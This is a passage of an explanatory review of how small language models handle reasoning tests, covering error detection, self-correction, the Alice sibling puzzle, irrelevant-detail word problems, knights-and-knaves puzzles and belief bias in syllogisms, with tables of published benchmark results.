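Tests of whether small models can recognise errors at all provide better evidence against self-critique. Zheng and colleagues gave models the annotated GSM8K solutions, asked them to find the first wrong step, if any, and took a majority vote over eight attempts.

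| Model | Found the first error (%) | Accepted a faultless solution (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 42.5 | 7.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4 | 6.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40.6 | 33.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | 15.5 | 100.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 62.8 | 96.9 |

Llama 3.1 8B flagged errors in almost every correct solution, while Qwen 2.5 Math 7B accepted all the correct solutions but missed most errors in the faulty ones. Qwen 2.5 7B did better with greedy decoding, accepting 66.3% of the correct solutions, but it still rejected about one in three. A model that rejects correct solutions this often has many chances to spoil its own correct work when reviewing it.

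Models trained to score steps also often miss errors when the final answer is correct. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* tested nine of these models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on *ProcessBench* solutions that reach correct answers through faulty steps. Eight located fewer than 40% of the errors on average, and the best, which the paper introduced, located 53.9%.

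In *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2024) separated deciding whether to revise an answer from revising it. They tested Gemma 7B and Llama 2 13B with worked examples in the prompt. When the models did both tasks through prompting alone, their final accuracy fell. The researchers then trained each model to criticise and rewrite faulty solutions. The trained Gemma gained an average of 8.3 points across five datasets when GPT-4 decided which answers needed revision, but the gains were minor at best when a version of Gemma trained to make that decision replaced GPT-4.

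A reliable verifier was not enough without this training. When told exactly which GSM8K answers were wrong, the untrained Gemma corrected only 2.1% of them, compared with 17.4% after training. On CommonsenseQA, the untrained model corrected 22.4%, slightly fewer than the 25% expected from picking one of the other four options at random.

An outside check can also improve the steps without improving the answers. Hu and colleagues ran their solver during generation, and whenever a step failed, they gave the model an error report and had it try again. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of unverified steps fell on all eight benchmarks, which is expected because the same solver selected and scored the steps. Accuracy rose on three benchmarks, fell on four and stayed the same on one.

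## Puzzles altered so that the familiar solution fails

Writing out steps helps a 7B model little when it sets the problem up wrongly. On puzzles with a misleading detail or a small twist, models of this size often calculate correctly but answer a different question than the one asked. In these puzzles, called adversarial logic items, a familiar pattern, an irrelevant fact or a plausible belief points to the wrong answer. The better 7B models gained 6 to 10 points from written steps on ordinary logic benchmarks, which were not designed around such traps.

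The best-known tests date from 2024, so most of their scores describe an older generation of small models.

### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

Alice has 3 brothers and 6 sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is 7, because Alice is his sister too. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024), in *Alice in Wonderland*, gave this question to dozens of models without worked examples. They used three endings, which match the three prompts in the bakery example: an instruction to give only the answer, a simple request to solve the problem, and an instruction to think carefully and double-check the path to the solution before answering.

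They wrote four versions with different numbers and collected at least 30 responses for each combination of model, version and prompt. The table shows accuracy averaged over all versions and prompts, next to the GSM8K scores the paper lists for the same models.

| Model | Alice puzzle (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5 | 79.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 40.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 1 | 62.5 |
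| Gemma 7B | 0 | 46.4 |

GPT-4o scored 65% and Claude 3 Opus 43%, but many other large models did as badly as the small ones. Llama 3 70B, for example, also got 5%.

Randomly guessing a number from 0 to 10 would be right about 10% of the time. Four of the five 7B models did worse, so they were making a systematic error. The most common wrong answer across models was the number of Alice's sisters, which leaves out Alice herself. A majority vote over many responses would therefore produce the same wrong answer.

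Llama 2 7B has the lowest GSM8K score in the table but the highest score on the puzzle. Its puzzle score comes mostly from one of the four versions. If it never solved the other three, it must have solved that one about half the time.

These averages also limit how much written steps can have helped or harmed accuracy. If the three prompts counted equally and Llama 3 8B gave all its correct answers under one of them, its accuracy under that prompt would still be only about 16%. The same calculation gives less than 5% for Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B. Written steps therefore produced no gain here comparable to the 67 points that Llama 3.1 8B gained from them on GSM8K.

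The comparison is also slightly unfair to written steps. For models with low scores, Nezhurina and colleagues read the responses and marked a right answer as wrong if it came from mistakes that cancelled out. A response containing only a number has no reasoning to inspect, so this correction could lower scores only where the model had written out its reasoning. Across all the models, average accuracy under the answer-only prompt was similar to that under the other two, and the request to think carefully did somewhat better than the plain question. Adding "step by step" to that request made no noticeable difference.

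### Does the question itself cause the failure?

The puzzle assumes that all the siblings share the same parents. If some were half-siblings, Alice's brother could have sisters who are not related to her, and the question would have no definite answer. But Alice is her brother's sister under any ordinary reading, so this ambiguity does not justify leaving her out. Nezhurina and colleagues also wrote a version that removes the ambiguity by asking about friends instead, and stating that everyone mentioned is friends with everyone else and has no other friends. Models still did poorly on this version, especially the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families.

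Three control questions keep the facts about Alice's family but ask for something easier:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | The number of brothers |
| How many siblings does Alice have? | Brothers plus sisters |
| How many girls are there in total? | Sisters plus one |

The last control requires the same addition as the original puzzle. Most models that had failed the puzzle solved all three controls nearly every time. Llama 3 8B was less consistent, but its most common answer was correct on the versions of the first two controls with published answer counts.

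NuminaMath-7B, which had won a competition with olympiad-style problems, scored close to zero on the puzzle and far higher on the controls. It could parse the sentence, add the numbers and count Alice as a girl, but it failed to infer that the sisters of Alice's brother are the girls in the family.

The differences between the four versions are harder to interpret. GPT-4 solved one version almost every time and another almost never. Nezhurina and colleagues collected 60 responses per version for these comparisons, which gives a standard error of at most 6.5 percentage points, so random variation between responses cannot explain the gap. They conclude that changing the numbers alone can break the model's reasoning. However, the versions also differ in the order of the facts:

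| Version | Facts in the order given | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 brothers, 6 sisters | 7 |
| 2 | 2 sisters, 4 brothers | 3 |
| 3 | 4 sisters, 1 brother | 5 |
| 4 | 4 brothers, 1 sister | 2 |

Versions 3 and 4 mention the brothers and sisters in opposite orders, and GPT-4 did badly on version 3 and well on version 4. Order can't be the whole explanation, because the accuracy of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, ranged from below 10% to above 90% on a harder puzzle about two circles of colleagues when only one number in the puzzle changed. Both results come from larger models. Most of the 7B models scored too close to zero on the original puzzle to show any such variation.

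Asking the same question 60 times also says little about other questions. Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge that they tested too few versions and that a program should generate more. To combine average accuracy with consistency, they propose the score

*R* = *H* × *p̄*,

where *p̄* is the average accuracy over *K* versions and *H* measures how evenly the correct answers are spread:

*H* = −(1 / log *K*) Σ *xᵢ* log *xᵢ*, with *xᵢ* = *pᵢ* / Σ *pⱼ*.

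A model with 13% accuracy on each of four versions has *H* = 1 and *R* = 0.13. A model with 52% on one version and 0% on the rest has the same average accuracy, but its *H* and *R* are both 0. The score would show if a success like Llama 2 7B's came from a single version, but it cannot distinguish between models that fail on every version.

### Five small kiwis

Adding a remark that doesn't affect the solution can reduce accuracy as much as changing what the question asks. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates by replacing names and numbers with variables and adding constraints, such as divisibility, to keep the answers sensible. They then generated 50 variants per template, or 5,000 questions. They also made harder sets by adding conditions that affect the answer, such as a phone call price that falls again after 25 minutes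 and a discount on large bills.

The GSM-NoOp set instead adds a statement that sounds relevant but requires no operation. In the published example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He still has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Llama 3 8B correctly calculated 88 for Sunday, but then subtracted the five small kiwis to get 83 and answered 185. OpenAI's o1-mini made the same mistake.

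The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two more conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 56.0 | 50.0 | 10.8 | 15.9 |
| Mathstral 7B | 80.0 | 74.0 | 35.5 | 20.4 |
| Phi-3-small (7B) | 89.0 | 83.7 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |

The remark lowered these models' accuracy by 34 to 59 points compared with the questions that only had new names and numbers. For all of them except Mistral, it lowered accuracy more than two extra conditions that actually made the problem longer. GPT-4o lost 32 points and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, lost 15.

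Some of the exact figures are doubtful. The published results for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B are identical for the base and instruction-tuned versions in several columns, including the spread between sets, so a copying error seems likely. Llama's scores on the new questions fit the instruction-tuned model better, since the base model got only 61% on the originals. The Mistral figures have no such duplicates and show the same sharp drop.

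Every prompt contained eight worked examples and "Let's think step by step", so these are few-shot results. Mirzadeh and colleagues found in preliminary tests that the number of examples made little difference. They also tried two sets of examples that should have helped models disregard the irrelevant remark. In the first, all eight examples were variants of the same question without the remark, and the solutions showed exactly which steps were needed. This helped some weaker models considerably but left several stronger ones at about the same level. In the second, the examples were other questions with irrelevant remarks, and the solutions did not use those remarks. Llama 3 8B did no better with this set.

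The study has no direct-answer condition, so it cannot show whether written steps help or hurt on these questions. A rough comparison suggests that they provide little of their usual gain. Llama 3.1 8B scored 18.5% on ordinary GSM8K when Sprague and colleagues had it answer without written steps, and Llama 3 8B scored 18.6% with written steps on questions containing an irrelevant remark. However, the models and prompts differ, and the remark would probably lower direct-answer accuracy too. Running both prompts on the same NoOp questions would measure the effect of written steps directly.

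The main problem is the plan for the solution, not the calculation. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations that Gemma 2 9B wrote and found 98.3% of them correct on the questions with new names and numbers, and 97.1% on those with two more conditions. In the kiwi example, every calculation is correct, but the subtraction does not belong in the solution. Written steps help a 7B model mostly by letting it carry out a plan, and here the remark leads to the wrong plan.

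This would also explain why irrelevant details did not hurt Llama 3.1 8B's performance in *Fragile Thoughts*. The details appeared in a partly finished solution, whose correct steps probably already made clear what to calculate.

### Noise and reasonable misreadings

Mirzadeh and colleagues also make a much weaker claim, that accuracy drops when only names and numbers change. They treated each model's score on the 100 original questions as exact and tested whether the scores on the 50 new sets differed from it. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) objected that the original score is itself an estimate from a small sample, so a test should allow for error in both the original and new scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not statistically significant under those assumptions.

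The largest drop in the table, 7.9 points for Gemma 2 9B, shows how close the case is. With 100 original questions and 5,000 new ones, a two-sample test gives

*z* = 0.079 / √(0.793 × 0.207 × (1/100 + 1/5000)) = 1.93,

just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Llama 3 8B did not drop at all.

The variation between the 50 sets is also no larger than chance would produce. If Gemma had an independent 79.1% chance of answering each question correctly, its scores on sets of 100 would have a standard deviation of 4.1 points, and the best and worst of 50 such sets would differ by about 18 points. The observed figures are 3.0 and about 12.

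In reply, Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that a model that understood a question would solve it every time, whatever names it used, so independent chances are the wrong standard. This is a reasonable definition of understanding, but it does not show that the average fell. Their question-by-question comparison is better evidence, because Gemma sometimes failed a renamed version of a problem it had originally solved. Counting these failures is like counting the broken items in a comparison of two prompts.

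The NoOp result holds regardless. Even if each set of 5,000 questions carried only as much information as 100 independent ones, the drop for every model in the table would exceed five standard errors.

Another objection is that some of the remarks could mislead people too, because people normally assume that a question mentions a fact for a reason. One NoOp item asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. Both o1 models compared only the items left after the donation and got $39 instead of $60, and a careful person might do the same. The mistake is harder to excuse in the kiwi question, because small kiwis still count toward the total. Mirzadeh and colleagues report no human scores, so their data don't show how many of the errors people would also make.

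### Changed statements and reordered premises

Logic puzzles can be altered more cleanly, because a program can check the answer to every version. In the classic *knights and knaves* puzzles, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) alters these puzzles by changing one basic claim inside a statement or by replacing a whole statement.

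In one of its altered puzzles, Oliver says that he and Jacob are both knights. Jacob says that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight. The solution starts with Jacob:

1. If Jacob is a knight, his statement is true, so the two are of the same kind and Oliver is a knight.
2. If Jacob is a knave, his statement is false, so they are of different kinds and Oliver is again a knight.
3. Oliver is therefore telling the truth, and both are knights.

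If Oliver instead says that he is a knight and Jacob is a knave, the first two steps still hold, but Jacob is now a knave. The two versions differ by only one word, but a model that repeats a memorized solution to one will get the other wrong. Replacing more text does not always change the answer. In another altered version, Oliver says that if he is a knight, then so is Jacob. The answer is still that both are knights.

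A puzzle about two people has only four possible answers, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. To detect memorisation in a 7B model, an experimenter should take puzzles that the model has solved, alter them so that the answer changes, and count how often the model repeats the old answer. Accuracy alone would not distinguish this error from ordinary failures of logic.

Changing the order of a puzzle's premises does not change its answer. *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models do best when the premises appear in the order a solution uses them. When a model has to go back and forth through the text, performance can drop by more than 30%. People also prefer a convenient order, but it affects them much less. The paper reports the same effect in mathematics on R-GSM, a set of reordered word problems.

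That figure does not show how much accuracy a 7B model would lose, or whether it would lose more when answering directly. Written steps could help, because the model can copy the premises into its rationale in the order it needs. They could also hurt if the model works through the premises in the order given and draws a conclusion before it reaches one that matters. An experiment would need to test both prompts on the same problems, with the premises in both orders.

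### Four ways to go wrong

The published responses contain at least four different failures, which a single accuracy score treats as one.

| Failure | Example | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Applying a remembered template | After solved Alice puzzles, it adds one to the number of sisters even when the question is about brothers | Llama 3 70B, base |
| Turning an irrelevant fact into an operation | It subtracts the five small kiwis | Llama 3 8B |
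| Dropping a premise | It forgets that Alice is her brother's sister | Claude 3 Opus |
| Contradicting its own steps | It writes database queries that would return 5, then answers 4 | Mixtral 8x22B |

Only the kiwi example comes from a 7B model. Neither Mirzadeh and colleagues nor Nezhurina and colleagues count how often each failure occurs, so the table shows only that these failures can happen.

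How confident a response sounds does not indicate whether it is correct. After leaving Alice out, Claude 3 Opus wrote that it had double-checked the reasoning and "can't find any mistakes in the logic". A rationale from OLMo 7B is easier to distrust. Given a puzzle with letters instead of numbers, the model produced a few lines of aimless algebra that ended with X = (X + Y) − Y. The equation is true but irrelevant to the question, so this response does not fit any of the four types.

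A wrong answer alone is often not enough to identify why a model failed. A model that answers that Alice's brother has 6 sisters may have left Alice out of the count, or it may have applied a template that gives every sibling the stated number of sisters. To separate such causes, Nezhurina and colleagues added the words "Alice is female", which the pronoun "she" already implied. Several large models improved, which suggests that they had been failing to account for her sex. Llama 3 8B's accuracy stayed close to zero, so the lack of this reminder did not explain its failures.

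The failures also differ in how the rationale relates to the answer. Mixtral wrote correct queries, but a reader can see that its answer did not rely on them. When the researchers gave it the queries without the surrounding text, it usually worked out the correct result.

In the kiwi example, the answer does follow from the steps. The rationale is unsound, but it may still be faithful. An experimenter could test this as in the bakery example, by changing "88 − 5 = 83" to a line that keeps all 88 kiwis. An answer of 190 would show that Llama 3 8B relied on the written step.

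### Newer models and leaked puzzles

The puzzles have been public since 2024, so a high score is now weak evidence of reasoning ability. Llama 3.1 8B originally scored close to zero on all four versions of the Alice puzzle. After Nezhurina and colleagues trained it on examples made from the same template, it solved most versions nearly every time, including ones that replaced Alice with Bob.

They then tried a related puzzle: Alice has 3 sisters and her brother Bob has 6 brothers, so how many brothers does Alice have? The answer is 7, because Bob is also her brother. The trained model did poorly on this puzzle, and its results varied widely between versions. Training had taught it how to answer one kind of question without teaching it to add the person a sibling count leaves out. This is the clearest evidence that an 8B model can apply a learned template where it does not fit.

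Larger reasoning models did better. In early 2025, Nezhurina et al. tested several models trained on long rationales from stronger models, using three less exposed puzzles, including the ones about friends and colleagues. Most of the 32B and 70B models averaged between 40% and 60%, while the 7B and 8B models stayed below 20%. Each response could use at least 32,000 tokens, so the length limit probably doesn't explain the difference.

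Those tests predate Qwen3-8B, whose thinking mode more than tripled its accuracy on the ZebraLogic puzzles. A model that good at searching through possibilities might well account for the missing sister. It might also have seen the puzzle in training, so a fair retest would use newly written puzzles.

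## Syllogisms whose validity conflicts with belief

Writing out steps can make a 7B model less likely to accept an invalid argument just because its conclusion is true, but the benefit depends on the model. In the most direct comparison, Qwen 2.5 7B improved greatly, Gemma 2 9B improved moderately, and Mistral 7B barely changed. These syllogisms mislead a model through its knowledge of the world, rather than through wording as the sibling and kiwi puzzles do.

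### Form and belief

A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, which relate categories using "all", "no", "some" or "some are not". It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever both premises are true. Take this example:

- All things with engines need oil.
- All cars need oil.
- Therefore, all cars have engines.

The conclusion is believable, but the syllogism is invalid. The premises place both cars and things with engines among things that need oil, but they don't imply that the two groups overlap. If "bicycles" replaces "cars", both premises stay true, because bicycle chains need oil, but the conclusion becomes false. Validity depends only on form, so this counterexample shows that every syllogism of this form is invalid.

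To separate form from belief, researchers write syllogisms of four kinds:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All things with engines need oil. All cars have engines. So all cars need oil. | All things with wheels have engines. All bicycles have wheels. So all bicycles have engines. |
| Invalid | All things with engines need oil. All cars need oil. So all cars have engines. | All things with engines need oil. All bicycles need oil. So all bicycles have engines. |

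Form and belief agree in the top left and bottom right cells, where a model that judges only by belief would get every answer right. In the other two cells, it would get every answer wrong. The belief effect, also called the content effect, is the difference:

belief effect = accuracy where form and belief agree − accuracy where they conflict.

A model that scores 95% on the first group and 65% on the second has a belief effect of 30 points. If the groups are the same size, its overall accuracy is 80%, but readers could not detect the belief effect from that figure alone. The overall scores on FOLIO and ContextHub have the same limitation.

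People show the effect too. Evans and colleagues found in 1983 that people tended to judge believable conclusions valid and unbelievable ones invalid (cited in *Instructed to Bias*, 2023).

### Judging validity with and without steps

Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared direct answers with chain-of-thought prompting on three 7B models. Their English dataset contains 2,780 syllogisms, balanced across the four kinds. They combined accuracy and the belief effect in one score:

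bias-penalised accuracy = accuracy × (1 − belief effect).

The model with 80% accuracy and a belief effect of 30 points would score 0.80 × 0.70 = 56%. Flipping a coin would score 50%, since its accuracy is 50% and it has no belief effect.

| Model | Score, direct → written steps | Largest possible belief effect, direct → written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50.8 → 81.7 | 37 → 13 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51.8 → 69.9 | 37 → 22 |
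| Mistral 7B | 30.2 → 34.3 | 58 → 53 |

The last column follows from the scores. Neither group's accuracy can exceed 100%, so a model with a belief effect of Δ has an overall accuracy of at most 1 − Δ/2. Its score is therefore at most (1 − Δ/2)(1 − Δ), so a model's score limits how large Δ can be.

Qwen's belief effect clearly narrowed, to at most 13 points with written steps. The paper also reports how much Qwen's accuracy rose under a different intervention, which implies that about 80% of its direct answers were correct and that the belief effect in those answers was close to the 37-point ceiling.

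Gemma's belief effect must also have narrowed if more than 66% of its direct answers were correct. That is likely, because *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports 85% accuracy for the same model on similar syllogisms.

Mistral is harder to judge. If its accuracy with steps was at least 50%, its belief effect was still between 31 and 53 points. To save computation, Maraia and colleagues scored written steps on only a third of the data, or about 930 syllogisms, so Mistral's 4-point gain could be due to chance. The gains for Qwen and Gemma are far too large to be due to chance.

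The benefit was smaller in other languages. Qwen's average score across six widely used languages, including French and Chinese, rose from 42.9 to 57.7. Its average across Bengali, Swahili and Telugu stayed at about 55. A score that close to 50 may mean the model was largely guessing, so it is weak evidence about whether reasoning steps reduce the influence of belief in those languages.

Results from other models, most of them larger, agree with the English results. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) tested ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the belief effect from 34.8 to 9.6 points for Qwen 2.5 32B and from 21.3 to 1.4 for Qwen3-14B. The difference between the two prompts was significant across the ten models as a group, but this does not show that each model improved.

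Most of Qwen3-14B's improvement came from valid syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions, where its accuracy rose from 60.9% to 92.5%. When answering directly, it had rejected many of these syllogisms because of their conclusions.

The same study suggests why belief interferes. The researchers found one direction in the models' activations for "valid" and another for "plausible" by subtracting average activations, as Cox and colleagues did for "yes" and "no". On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the two had an average similarity of 0.53 to 0.64 in the two main models. Adding the plausibility direction to the activations could flip a model's verdict on validity. The similarity was this high under both prompts, even though written steps had removed most of the belief effect. The steps therefore probably help by giving the model a worked argument to follow, while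 its representations of the two concepts remain similar.

Maraia and colleagues warn that a rationale can have the same bias as the answer. A model may invent a flaw in a valid argument whose conclusion seems false, and its rationale would then look like careful logic. An experimenter could detect this by replacing the nouns with letters and asking again. If the verdict changes, the nouns influenced it, and a rationale that mentions only logical form omits that influence.

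### How large the effect is depends on the test

The same model can seem strongly biased in one study and only slightly biased in another. Valentino and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B judged 88.9% of syllogisms correctly without writing out steps. If their four groups were equally large, its belief effect was at most 22 points. The effect was about 37 points in the newer study. Both datasets use categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings, so the difference probably comes from the choice of syllogisms or the wording of the prompts.

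Size does not predict the effect well either. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports these accuracies, in percent:

| Model | Form and belief agree | Form and belief conflict | Belief effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0 | 35.2 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.6 | 57.7 | 12.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3 | 53.6 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B, thinking version | 86.3 | 58.3 | 28.0 |
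| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2 | 98.4 | 0.8 |

Llama 3.1 8B has a smaller belief effect than the 70B model mainly because it is less accurate on syllogisms whose validity agrees with belief. A small belief effect can therefore come from low accuracy both on these syllogisms and on those whose validity conflicts with belief.

Training a model to reason does not guarantee a small effect either. Qwen3-Next's thinking version lost 28 points when form and belief conflicted, while GPT-OSS-20B, another reasoning model, lost almost nothing. *BIS Reasoning 1.0* (Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues, 2025), which presents a Japanese benchmark of valid syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions, nonetheless concludes that training for reasoning matters more than size alone.

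### When nothing follows

Small models have even more trouble recognising when no conclusion follows from two premises. The four kinds of premise and the possible orders of their terms give 64 combinations, 37 of which allow no conclusion about the two outer categories. In *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners*, Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi (2024) gave models two premises and nine options, including "Nothing follows". They used zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting and counted a response as correct if it included at least one correct conclusion.

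The study covers two models in the 7B class, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without instruction tuning. The table shows accuracy in percent. The human figures come from earlier experiments.

| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Nothing follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 53.7 | 47.8 | 3.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned | 32.2 | 19.3 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 70.7 | 52.6 | 0.8 |
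| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 78.2 | 64.8 | 30.3 |
| Humans | 44.6 | – | 41.0 |

For both instruction-tuned models, an unbelievable conclusion lowered accuracy by about 13 points. The paper reports relative losses of 40% for Llama 2 and 17% for the other model, but most of that difference comes from Llama 2's lower starting accuracy rather than a stronger bias. These figures cover only valid syllogisms, since the researchers wrote no unbelievable versions of the invalid ones.

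When "Nothing follows" is the correct answer, picking one of the nine options at random would find it 11% of the time. The base version of Llama 3 8B chose it less than 1% of the time, so it was biased against it. Instruction tuning raised this to 30%. Bertolazzi and colleagues say that this improvement comes with lower accuracy on valid syllogisms, but Llama 3 8B improved on those as well.

The experiment has no direct-answer condition, so it cannot show whether written steps helped. It also cut off the rationales of instruction-tuned models after 70 tokens, which is very little for comparing nine options. Some errors may therefore come from unfinished reasoning.

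An old psychological theory, the atmosphere theory, accounts for many of the mistakes. Under this theory, people choose a conclusion that sounds like the premises. Two "all" premises suggest an "all" conclusion, a negative premise suggests a negative conclusion, and a "some" premise suggests a "some" conclusion. The theory never predicts "Nothing follows" as an answer.

The theory matched 83% of the base Llama 3 8B's wrong answers on invalid syllogisms. Random wrong answers would match it about 25% of the time, because the theory ignores the order of the terms and so allows two of the eight possible conclusions.

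This complicates the car example, in which two "all" premises lead to a believable "all" conclusion. A model that accepts the argument may be relying on belief, on the repeated "all", or on both. The bicycle version separates the two influences because it also uses "all" throughout but has an unbelievable conclusion.

In *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023) removed the influence of belief by using categories with no obvious connection, such as hunters, analysts and swimmers. They compared Google's PaLM 2 models with 139 people. On the 27 premise pairs that allow a conclusion, the best model was right about 75% of the time and people about 50%.

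Many of the remaining errors were ones that people also make. Given "no artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists", the valid conclusion is that some chemists, namely the bakers, are not artists, but only 3% of the responses gave it. Most people conclude that no artists are chemists, although an artist could be a chemist without being a baker. Atmosphere theory also predicts this wrong answer. The PaLM 2 models shared the three strongest fallacies of this kind, and larger models were somewhat more prone to them.

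The models almost never answered "nothing follows", even though people sometimes did. Eisape and colleagues report that this problem was especially severe with zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting, and that posing the question another way could get the models to give that answer. Asking for steps may imply that some conclusion follows. The only 7B model they tested was a base version of Llama 2, which was about as accurate as people overall but failed on some syllogisms that people find easy.

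Fine-tuning largely solved the problem. Bertolazzi and colleagues trained the base Llama 3 8B on syllogisms made of invented words, where belief could not help. The model then recognised 97% of the cases in which nothing follows and did no worse on unbelievable conclusions than on believable ones. When it was given five worked examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, its accuracy on those cases was below 2%. A model of this size can learn the task but does not seem to learn it from ordinary training.

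### Reducing the influence of content

Valentino and colleagues changed models' activations instead of their prompts, shifting them along the difference between the average activations for correct verdicts and for wrong ones. The table shows the effect on direct, zero-shot answers.

| Model | Accuracy (%), before → after | Content-effect score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3 → 85.1 | 30.8 → 14.0 |
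| Gemma 2 9B | 85.0 → 83.3 | 8.5 → 1.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.9 → 89.9 | 5.4 → 1.0 |

These results are for the best of many steering strengths, so they somewhat overstate the method's performance. The content-effect score also differs from the belief effect defined above. Half of the score comes from the difference in accuracy between valid and invalid syllogisms, so a model that always answered "valid" would score 50 even though belief had no influence on its answers.

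Maraia and colleagues trained small networks to predict the activations that a syllogism would produce if letters replaced its nouns, then steered the model toward those activations. This raised bias-penalised accuracy to between 95% and 98% for the three 7B models, well above what they achieved by writing out steps. However, the networks were trained on syllogisms of the same kind, whereas a prompt requires no training data. Steering may also reduce accuracy on other tasks. When Valentino and colleagues applied their syllogism steering to PrOntoQA, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 62.2% to 52.2%, while Qwen 2.5 7B's rose from 53.6% to 56.4%.

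A simpler approach is to remove the content from the text. In 2026, SemEval, a recurring competition in language processing, set a task on separating form from content. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry that reduced content effects by converting each syllogism to its abstract structure. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) found that Qwen3 4B judged syllogisms poorly and showed a strong content effect. The model was more useful for translating syllogisms into formulas that a theorem prover could check.

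The competition's ranking says less about small differences than it seems to. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), the score is

accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect)).

A system that makes one mistake on a balanced test of 200 syllogisms has an accuracy of 99.5% and a gap of 1 percentage point between the two groups. If the formula uses percentage points, its score is 99.5 / (1 + ln 2) = 58.8, so a single error lowers the score by 41 points. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* criticises the metric for this sensitivity.

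### Asking a model to spot a fallacy

An older study suggests that 7B models could not reliably recognise invalid steps, an ability that would let them correct some of these errors themselves. In *A Closer Look at the Self-Verification Abilities of Large Language Models*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 4,640 reasoning steps, half of them correct and half containing one of 232 fallacies. GPT-4 drafted the faulty steps, and human experts revised them and wrote corrected versions with as few changes as possible.

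They tested four zero-shot prompts. The first asked whether the step was correct and allowed only "Yes" or "No". The second asked for "True" or "False", and the third added "Let's think step by step". The fourth described the task at length and reversed the labels, so that "Yes" meant the step contained a fallacy. The table shows accuracy in percent, and guessing would give 50.

| Model | Yes or no | True or false | Step by step | Long prompt, labels reversed |
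|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.5 | 52.0 | 51.0 | 50.0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 75.3 | 0.5 | 73.7 | 56.5 |
| InternLM 7B | 68.0 | 65.1 | 67.4 | 62.5 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 52.5 | 67.8 | 62.7 | 45.9 |
| Falcon 7B | 56.6 | 0.0 | 64.8 | 43.9 |

Llama 2 7B did better than chance only under the first prompt. Its scores under the other three were so close to 50% that it probably gave the same verdict nearly every time. Adding the name and definition of the relevant fallacy to the first prompt lowered its accuracy to 51.5%, but four worked examples raised it to 72.0%.

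Asking for steps lowered Llama 2 7B's accuracy by 15.5 points but raised Baichuan2's by 10.2 and Falcon's by 8.2. Formatting may explain part of these differences. Falcon's 0.0% and Vicuna's 0.5% in the second column almost certainly mean that the scoring program could not read their answers.

Even with its best zero-shot prompt, Llama 2 7B scored lower on errors of logical form (61.3%) than on errors of content (71.8%). On syllogisms alone, it scored 58.8%. In one published example of a content error, the conclusion is that something often seen during rainstorms causes floods. A model can reject that conclusion because it sounds absurd, without examining the argument. The conclusion in the car example sounds right, so a model that judged only by how the conclusion sounds would accept the fallacy.

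Checking a whole rationale is harder than checking one step. If Llama 2 7B judged each step correctly 66.5% of the time and its errors were independent, it would judge all five steps of a rationale correctly 0.665⁵ = 13% of the time. Hong and colleagues also tested steps written by others, but when a model checks its own argument, the belief that led to a mistake may also keep it from detecting the mistake.

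These models are now three years old, but later tests, in which Llama 3.1 8B rejected nearly every faultless GSM8K solution, give little reason to trust newer models' verdicts. Self-critique prompts also failed to improve rationales, so a model's "yes, this is valid" is weak evidence. A user could instead ask for a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If the model answers "bicycles", the user can check that case without relying on the model's judgment. If the model finds no such case, that would not prove the argument valid.
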